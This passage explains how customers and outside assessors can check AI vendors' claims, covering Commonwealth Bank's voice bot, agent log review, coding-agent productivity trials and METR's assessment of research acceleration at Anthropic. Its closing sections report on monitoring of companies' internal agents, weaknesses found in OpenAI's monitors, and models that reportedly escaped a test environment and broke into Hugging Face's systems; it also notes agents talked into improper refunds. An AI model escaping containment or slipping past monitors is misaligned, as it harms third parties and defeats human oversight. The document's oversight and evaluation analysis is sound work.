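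The most likely cause is that developers don't publish disappointing results. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this, though they say the reasons remain unclear. Governments and foundations expect a report on any trial they fund, but a company can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished. Wolf and colleagues also found a study in which a developer randomly assigned pupils to use its programme, then dropped some of them from that group. If those pupils were struggling, dropping them would have raised the group's average.

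Developers may also write their own tests. *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), a collection of research summaries, includes Cheung and Slavin's analysis of 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes, in which effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. A test written for a programme may measure more precisely what the programme teaches, but schools usually want to know whether pupils will also do better on other tests.

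Some of the difference may reflect real benefits. A company might train teachers more carefully in its own trial than for an ordinary customer, so that pupils in the trial learn more. The 1.7 is also an average over education products, so it may not hold for any one company. It can't be used to adjust Epic's figures downward, because an effect size and an AUROC measure different things.

Wolf and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they begin so that others can see if they later omit a result or change a measure. Hospitals could ask Epic to do the same. Before anyone looked at the scores, Epic and the hospitals would agree on the definition of sepsis, the patients to include and the time horizon, and Epic would name every site it planned to test.

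## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot: what a customer's own records can show

Hospitals could test Epic's models because they had records of which patients later fell ill. A bank keeps comparable records of its calls, payments and complaints, so it can check an AI agent without relying on the vendor's dashboard. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, had such records when it announced in July 2025 that a new voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. Within a month, the bank admitted that it still needed those jobs.

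### The claimed fall in calls

The bank began using the bot on its enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. Reuters (2025) reported that the bank confirmed the job cuts in late July. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

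Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

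The bank reversed the job cuts in August. In Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, a spokesperson says the bank's first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and offered the staff a choice of staying, moving to another role or leaving with a payment.

That statement does not mention calls. In *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, Lee cites the *Australian Financial Review* as reporting that the bank conceded calls had risen. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase would continue for several months. If so, the bank had probably seen the increase and expected it to pass.

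Even if the bot removed 2,000 calls a week, that alone could hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day. If each call took ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls would fill about nine full-time jobs. The average call would have to last 51 minutes to fill 45. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached staff by finding out in advance what each caller wanted, but the bank cited the number of calls as its evidence.

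The claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week was also less than 1% of the bank's total, based on the figure of 50,000 calls a day given by Microsoft, which helped build the bank's customer service platform. The fall may have been a larger share of calls to the line that the bot served, but ordinary weekly variation could still hide a change of that size or be mistaken for one.

Here the favourable figure came from the customer, which had its own reasons to believe it. The bank was investing more than A$2 billion in its operations, including technology. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, had said a record annual profit could have been higher with better use of AI, according to Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025).

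The union also had a stake in the result, and its evidence came from the people whose jobs were at risk. Overtime shows that staff were busier, but longer calls or sick colleagues could also have caused that. Without the call records, outsiders can't tell how much the number of calls rose or what effect the bot had.

But the staff were answering the phones, so within weeks they noticed what the bank had missed in its assessment. One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had spent several years writing scripts and testing answers for Bumblebee, a separate chatbot at the bank. By letting her go, the bank would probably have lost someone who knew where Bumblebee went wrong.

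Staff also see errors that never appear in an agent's log. CPA's *Finance workers*, a union article that the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper printed in November 2026, describes interviews with banking, insurance and pension workers who said that AI tools had given customers false information and that staff had to repair the damage. A company can use such interviews to decide which errors to count, although they don't measure how often those errors happen.

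The bank now has a new success rate that needs the same kind of check. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports the bank's figure: about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Depending on how the bank defines "resolved", that may include conversations where the customer ended the chat and phoned an hour later. If 80 in every 1,000 conversations were counted as resolved but led to such a call, the real rate would be no higher than 76.6%. The bank is well placed to check for these calls because the same platform handles its calls and messages.

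### What to record about each conversation

A vendor's customer has to join the agent's log to its own records to measure outcomes. In the earlier example, a bank has charged a woman twice. She phones on 3 March, and the vendor counts the call as a success if she doesn't phone again within a week.

| Part of the record | Entry in this case | Where the bank finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund of a duplicate $80 charge | Call recording |
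| Agent's actions | Found both charges, promised a refund | Agent's log |
| Handoff | None | Phone system |
| Repeat contact | Visited a branch on 9 March | Branch records |
| Final state | $80 refunded on 10 March, by branch staff | Ledger |
| Complaint or later refund | Complained about the delay on 12 March | Complaints database |

The vendor reports a success because the bank's customer went to a branch instead of phoning. The bank's records show that the agent never issued her refund and that an employee had to issue it.

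The record should include the request in the caller's own words. If it holds only the agent's summary, an agent that misunderstood her and then did the wrong task without error will look successful.

To check what the agent did, the customer needs more than a transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full log contains: the instructions and tools the agent started with, each step it took, each error message it received, and the final result. If software or a person graded the result, the log should also include the grading rules. The paper is about benchmark tests, but a live service needs the same details, because a reviewer who can't see the instructions can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one.

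The size of an error also matters, and a pass-or-fail count doesn't record it. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct sum. Each of those errors would count the same as a refund that is a dollar short.

When an agent hands a case to staff, the useful entries are the reason for the handoff and the minutes staff then spent on the case. An agent saves time when it passes on a well-prepared case, but if it has already changed the wrong account, staff may spend more time on the case than the agent saved.

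The bank should look for repeat contact under the caller's account, not the conversation number, because a branch visit or a new chat gets a new number. It also has to choose a period, such as 30 days, before looking at the results. Some people will return about something else, and counting those contacts as failures would overstate the agent's failure rate, so someone must check what each later contact was about.

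The final state of the bank's records is the strongest evidence, but not every request changes them. When a caller asks about a branch's opening hours, for example, a reviewer has to compare the bot's answer with the hours that applied that day. Complaints can arrive weeks after a call, so a success rate for March is provisional until at least the end of April.

Vendors store these details in different formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes common names for items like the model used and the tools called. A customer that receives logs in a shared format can compare two vendors' agents, or change vendors without rebuilding its checks. The customer still has to add the final state from its own systems.

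### Reviewing 400 conversations

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises starting by deciding what the analysis is for. A bank disputing its bill should sample from the conversations the vendor charged for. If it is deciding how many staff to keep, it should sample from everyone who asked for help. Either way, it should use its own phone or messaging records where it can, because a vendor's export may omit conversations the vendor did not count.

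If reviewers check n conversations chosen at random and find a success rate p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is widest when p is 50%. For a sample of 400 conversations, that widest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The total number of conversations hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for a bank with two million conversations a month as for one with 20,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, or 1,600.

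Suppose the vendor counts 256 of the 400 as successes, a rate of 64%. Reviewers trace all 400 and find that the agent solved 160, all of which the vendor had also counted as successes. The true success rate is then 40%, give or take 5 points. The vendor counted 96 of the 240 failures as successes, so the false success rate is also 40%, give or take about 6 points.

Sometimes reviewers won't be able to establish the outcome, for instance because the caller has closed the account. If that happened in 40 of the 240 cases, the success rate would be between 40% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error. Dropping those 40 would give a single figure of 44%, but that assumes the agent did as well with people who left the bank as with everyone else.

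A sample of 400 gives little information about small groups or rare harms. If it includes 40 callers over 80, the margin of error for them is about 15 percentage points. If reviewers find no serious errors, the shortcut used for Pieces' hallucination rate puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.75%. At two million conversations a month, that would still allow up to 15,000 conversations with serious errors. For rare events, software can instead search every log for warning signs, such as a refund above a certain amount. Kirgis and colleagues advise designing such a search to miss as little as possible, since people can easily discard false alarms.

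Two people should review each conversation separately, without seeing the vendor's verdict or each other's, a method called blind double review. A reviewer who knows that the vendor counted a conversation as a success may look less hard for a failure. A third person settles disagreements. One reviewer could come from the team that bought the agent and the other from the staff who answer calls, so that their interests are opposed.

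Raw agreement between reviewers can flatter them, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each reviewer marks 40% of conversations as solved, they would agree by chance 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Kappa can fall well short of 1 even for judgements that look simple. It was 0.64 when Pan and colleagues had three people sort deployed agents by industry. Low agreement usually means that the definition of a solved problem needs more work. Even when agreement is high, the verdicts may be wrong, because two people who read only the transcript may both believe a promise that the bank never kept.

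PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes an agent at BNY, an American bank, that can draft a reply to a fund manager whose transfer has not settled. A human manager reviews the draft before it goes out. A bank could count the agent's errors with little extra work by comparing each draft with the email it sends, though the count would be too low if busy reviewers approved drafts without checking them. PYMNTS also reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. That figure is closer to a measure of outcomes than an error count is, but a bank would also need to know how many closed cases it later had to reopen.

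AI judges can reduce how much people have to read. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used an AI judge also had people review results. In two cases, the judge sent doubtful answers to experts, and the team also checked a random sample of the answers the judge had scored with high confidence. Without that sample, nobody would see the mistakes among those high-confidence scores, as may have happened at Pieces.

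A review can also show that an agent is better than its score. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark of 50 simulated airline customer service tasks and found faults in 25. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated traveller ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The score was the share of tasks an agent got right in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they averaged under 2% on the faulty ones.

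The researchers had started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. A company that reads only the conversations behind complaints makes the opposite mistake, because it is more likely to notice faults that raised the vendor's score. Its sample should include both conversations counted as successes and conversations counted as failures.

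Kirgis and colleagues also looked for cases where a user had talked the agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. In a live service, a caller who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to phone again. A vendor that counts a call as a success when the caller doesn't phone back would count this one, and the bank would pay for both the refund and the vendor's fee.

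### Callers whom the agent does not serve

Tracing each conversation shows whether the caller's problem was solved, but not what would have happened without the agent. Commonwealth Bank and its staff may have disagreed partly because they made different comparisons. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls, while the staff compared their workload before and after the bot was introduced.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Without a bot, 1,000 people phone and 40 phone again, so staff answer 1,040 calls. With a bot that settles 100 cases, 900 callers reach staff and 60 people phone again, so staff answer 960. If 10% more people then start phoning for reasons unrelated to the bot, staff answer 1,056 calls, which is more than before the bot arrived but fewer than the 1,144 they would have answered without it. The bot has removed 88 calls, but the bank still needs at least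 as many staff as before. It may need more, because the calls that a bot settles are probably the shortest.

To measure the 88, the bank needs a comparison group of similar callers whom the agent does not serve. It could send a random tenth of callers straight to staff and compare calls per person, staff time and final outcomes between the two groups. It should assign people by account, so that someone who phones again stays in the same group. Because the assignment is random, anything else that drives up calls, such as an interest rate change or a fault in the bank's app, would affect both groups alike.

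Comparing the months before and after a launch is easier but much weaker. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank has credited its AI messaging app with cutting call centre waiting times by 40%. If the bank simply compared two periods, extra overtime would have improved the result. A random comparison, however, would understate how much waiting time the agent saves, because when the agent takes some of the calls, the queue gets shorter for everyone, including the comparison group.

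In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Comparison is difficult because an agent often replaces a mixture of software and staff procedures. The team behind one human resources agent could not easily separate the two. Many teams instead run A/B tests, which give users one of two versions at random. If both versions are agents, the test shows which is better but not whether either is better than having no agent.

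A company has to run the comparison before it cuts the jobs, because afterwards it won't have the staff to serve the comparison group.

### Access, privacy and changing versions

The customer owns the ledger, but the vendor often holds the agent's log. A third company may hold parts of that log, because many vendors build their agents on someone else's model. Kirgis and colleagues found that even in benchmark tests it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, since the instructions come from several sources. Shashank Verma, Commonwealth Bank's head of engineering, told Microsoft that "SaaS platforms can't be black boxes" for a company with millions of customer interactions. (SaaS is software that the vendor runs and the customer rents.) Microsoft engineers worked beside the bank's own in Sydney, which few customers could arrange.

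Most customers will have to rely on the contract. Before signing, a customer can ask the vendor to provide a complete log of each conversation, including the version of the agent, and to keep it until the period for complaints has passed. The customer can also ask for the right to test the agent, show the logs to an auditor and publish the results. It should have any ban on testing removed at this stage, as one law school did, because it will have less bargaining power after signing. Some laws require companies to keep logs, but the customer may still be unable to get them.

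Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit access. A log can reveal how the product works, and it contains callers' private information. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Removing the account number would make it impossible to find the caller's refund, so the bank could replace it with a random code and keep the key that links the two. An outside reviewer could then see that case 218 ended without a refund without learning who the caller was.

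For a large customer, review costs little compared with the agent's fees. If two people each review the same 400 conversations at 15 minutes per conversation, the work takes 200 hours, or $4,800 at $24 an hour. A customer that pays Intercom $0.99 for each of 50,000 resolutions a month spends $148,500 a quarter, so a quarterly review would add around 3%. For a small shop, the same review might cost more than the agent, but a shop with 40 conversations a month can read them all, as bosbeest did.

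Agents also change while people are measuring them. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on closed models, which the developer can update or withdraw. One team kept old models running beside new ones because a new model could break a working agent. If a vendor updates its agent halfway through a review of 400 conversations, the customer has about 200 for each version, with a margin of error of 7 points on each. Even with 400 for each, the margin on the difference is about 7 points, so a real improvement of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. A customer that wants to detect smaller changes can count repeat contacts automatically for every caller and use human reviewers only to check what those contacts mean.

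## Coding and research agents: AI companies' productivity figures and METR's checks

Software companies keep every version of their code, so they can check a coding agent's work about as thoroughly as a bank can check its calls. Their records show what the agent wrote but not how long the programmers would have taken without it, so the records alone can't establish how much time the agent saved, which is the benefit vendors mainly advertise. The time saved also matters to people who will never buy a coding agent, because AI companies use their own agents to develop new models, and a large saving would mean that AI research is speeding up.

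### What the usual figures leave out

Early coding tools suggested a few lines at a time, and their makers counted how many suggestions programmers accepted. Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30, then deletes 10 of those within the hour and rewrites another 5. The acceptance rate is 30%, though she kept only 15 suggestions unchanged, and the rate doesn't account for the time she spent reading all 100.

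Agents now write whole code changes, so companies count the code they merge, or add to the shared codebase. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. That share alone does not show that the company produces code faster. A 90% share could mean that programmers write as much as before and Claude adds nine times that amount, or that Claude writes code the programmers would otherwise have written and total output is unchanged.

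OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. This figure measures effort rather than results, and an agent can be idle for much of its running time. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their running time waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues object that AI companies disclose such figures voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics, which makes the companies hard to compare.

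Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tried to work out what this implies for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. One simple economic model treats research output as

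code^a × other work^(1 − a),

where a is the weight of coding in the result. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2 if the weight is one third, and about 1.5 if it is one fifth.

In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. The result assumes that a line of new code does as much as a line of old code, and does it as well. If agents need twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in useful code. With code given a weight of one third, the gain in researchers' output then falls from 2 times to about 1.6 times.

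Many vendors ask users how much time they save, but users have to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool. Speed also differs from value, and METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of AI users because people may take on extra tasks that AI can do quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. A programmer whose agent builds a chart in ten minutes might report saving five hours, even though she would never have spent five hours on it.

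### Experiments with programmers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 95 freelance programmers. The researchers asked them all to write a small web server and let about half use the coding tool GitHub Copilot. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the tool cut the time by 55.8%. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

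The tool was assigned at random, so the companies' stake could not affect which programmers got it. But every participant wrote the same short program from scratch, whereas much paid programming consists of changing a large system that other people wrote. A buyer with such a system could not assume a time saving near 55.8%.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied Copilot in conditions closer to ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave the tool to randomly chosen developers as they did their usual jobs. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. Microsoft employees were again among the authors, but the estimate was much smaller than the earlier one, since cutting the time by 55.8% would let a programmer do 126% more. The study counted tasks as pull requests, which are packages of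 changes that a programmer submits for approval, so the count would also rise if developers split their work into smaller packages.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, which had no coding tool to sell. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

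The trial is good evidence against relying on the time savings users report, but it provides little evidence about how today's agents affect programmers, because its data come from February to June 2025. One of the 16 developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the slowdown three months later would be mistaken. The same developer had kept tasks out of the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most.

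METR also had AI agents attempt tasks from the trial without human help. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agents' code often passed the automatic tests but rarely passed a manual review. A vendor that counted passed tests as successes would have reported much better results than the software's maintainers would.

### METR's second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, when programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It kept 10 of the original 16 developers and recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. It also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

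| Experiment | Developers | Result with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, one set task | 95 | 55.8% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Copilot at three companies | 4,867 | 26% more tasks | about 6% to 46% more |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025: returning developers | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025: new developers | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

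Both newer results suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

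Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. With AI, all ten take seven hours instead of ten, a saving of 30%. If she submits only the six to the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when random assignment barred them from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Other developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and could not say how long any one task had taken.

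METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials in the hope that more developers would accept random assignment. It could also randomly assign some developers to use AI for everything and others for nothing, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people might then join. If METR set the tasks itself, it would solve that problem but bring back the main weakness of the GitHub experiment.

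The second trial was independent of vendors, but its estimate was probably still too low, so a buyer can't assume that an independent figure is accurate. A company that wants its own estimate would do best to run the comparison while its programmers are still willing to work without the agent.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic also has to judge how much AI speeds up its own research, and its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the use of AI must be a plausible cause of the faster improvement, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

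Anthropic's first attempts to measure this were weak. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was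 "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

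### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR published that review on 5 November, together with a longer study. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

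The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers chance variation but not the choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

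Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) An outsider who could test only Anthropic's released models would have estimated a smaller acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that even METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or internal systems.

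METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and the causes add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. On those numbers, Anthropic could correctly say that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But nobody can measure AI's effect on research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have imagined a wider margin than Anthropic's own estimate gave.

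Anthropic soon changed its position, writing at the start of November in a filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Why a vendor might prefer a low figure

A company that sells coding agents usually gains from a large productivity figure, and eight times as much merged code is good advertising for Claude. In a risk report, a large figure is less welcome because it means the company has reached a danger level it defined itself. It also strengthens the case for slowing AI development, and AP (2026) reported METR's finding in the context of calls for a slowdown. Competitors might also respond to a high figure by automating more of their own research.

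Anthropic also had reasons to prefer a high figure. It was about to sell shares, and investors may pay more for a company whose models improve quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, and a high figure would have supported his case. It is therefore hard to say whether a high or a low figure would have served the company better overall.

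The public version of the August report made the factor seem lower by omitting that the true figure might exceed two. The omission may have been ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which METR needed to make its criticism, so the company probably wasn't determined to hide the higher possibility.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's study before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended on them.

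A table in the study lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better methods, rather than more computing power, improve the models) or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable because a rival that learned which methods had worked at Anthropic could skip many failed experiments, and faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk that METR was studying.

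Readers still can't tell whether Anthropic needed to redact so much. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another group of experts might have reached a different number, so it matters more that only one outside group saw the evidence than it would if the evidence had been clear.

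Anyone could follow the ShotSpotter consultants' calculation of 97% accuracy, but it covered only the errors that police had reported. METR saw far more of the evidence it needed but could explain less of it to readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions except where noted. Such statements let readers tell when they can rely on a report's public evidence and when its conclusions also depend on evidence METR isn't allowed to publish.

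Anthropic also dropped one of METR's checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Dropping the check may matter more than a redaction, because METR can still tell readers its view of redacted evidence that it has seen.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on evaluators' private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether people could lose control of AI systems, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot find mistakes in it or develop better methods. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He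 endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the evidence while keeping it from the company's rivals, provided they kept it confidential.

### What the companies disclose about monitoring

AI companies also publish figures that are unlikely to help them sell agents. Pistillo and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own disclosures, that the company's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and that people review about 50 of them. Other software filters and summarises the flagged records first, so people see only what it passes on. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out these figures.

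The figure does not show how much harmful work the software fails to flag. Outsiders have looked for such gaps at OpenAI. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

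### METR's independence

METR relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does not take money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones. But METR states on its website that AI companies give it access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text they use to set charges. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the acceleration study, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

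METR depends on the companies in other ways. It noted in the study that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work.

In September, Amodei had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, although a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff,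 and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted.

METR has since publicly disagreed with the wording of Anthropic's August report, disclosed the redactions and reported the cancelled check, so its ties did not keep it quiet. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR could only report the cancellation, not reverse it.

### Placing assessors inside AI companies

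On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

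*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such arrangements could work. Evaluators have mostly tested AI models from outside, through the same kind of connection customers use. Such testing shows what a model can do but not how the company supervises the agents working on its own systems. An assessor embedded in the company can question staff, follow up on surprises and read sensitive files without the files leaving the company.

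Two early checks were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

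Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work. They would also get anything else they asked for, unless the company had a specific reason to refuse and shared it with them. If Anthropic had agreed to such terms, it would at least have had to tell METR why it cancelled the check on computing power.

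The company would see each report before publication and could redact only sensitive information, under a narrow definition agreed in advance. The assessor would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The assessor would also tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions, which METR already had the right to do. A narrower definition might not have changed much in November, since details of a company's research methods would probably count as sensitive under almost any definition.

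AI companies have some reason to be wary of letting assessors in. An assessor may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment and later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a rival. Companies may also fear that an assessor's findings will bring lawsuits or bad publicity, though the possibility of such findings is a reason for the public to want assessors let in.

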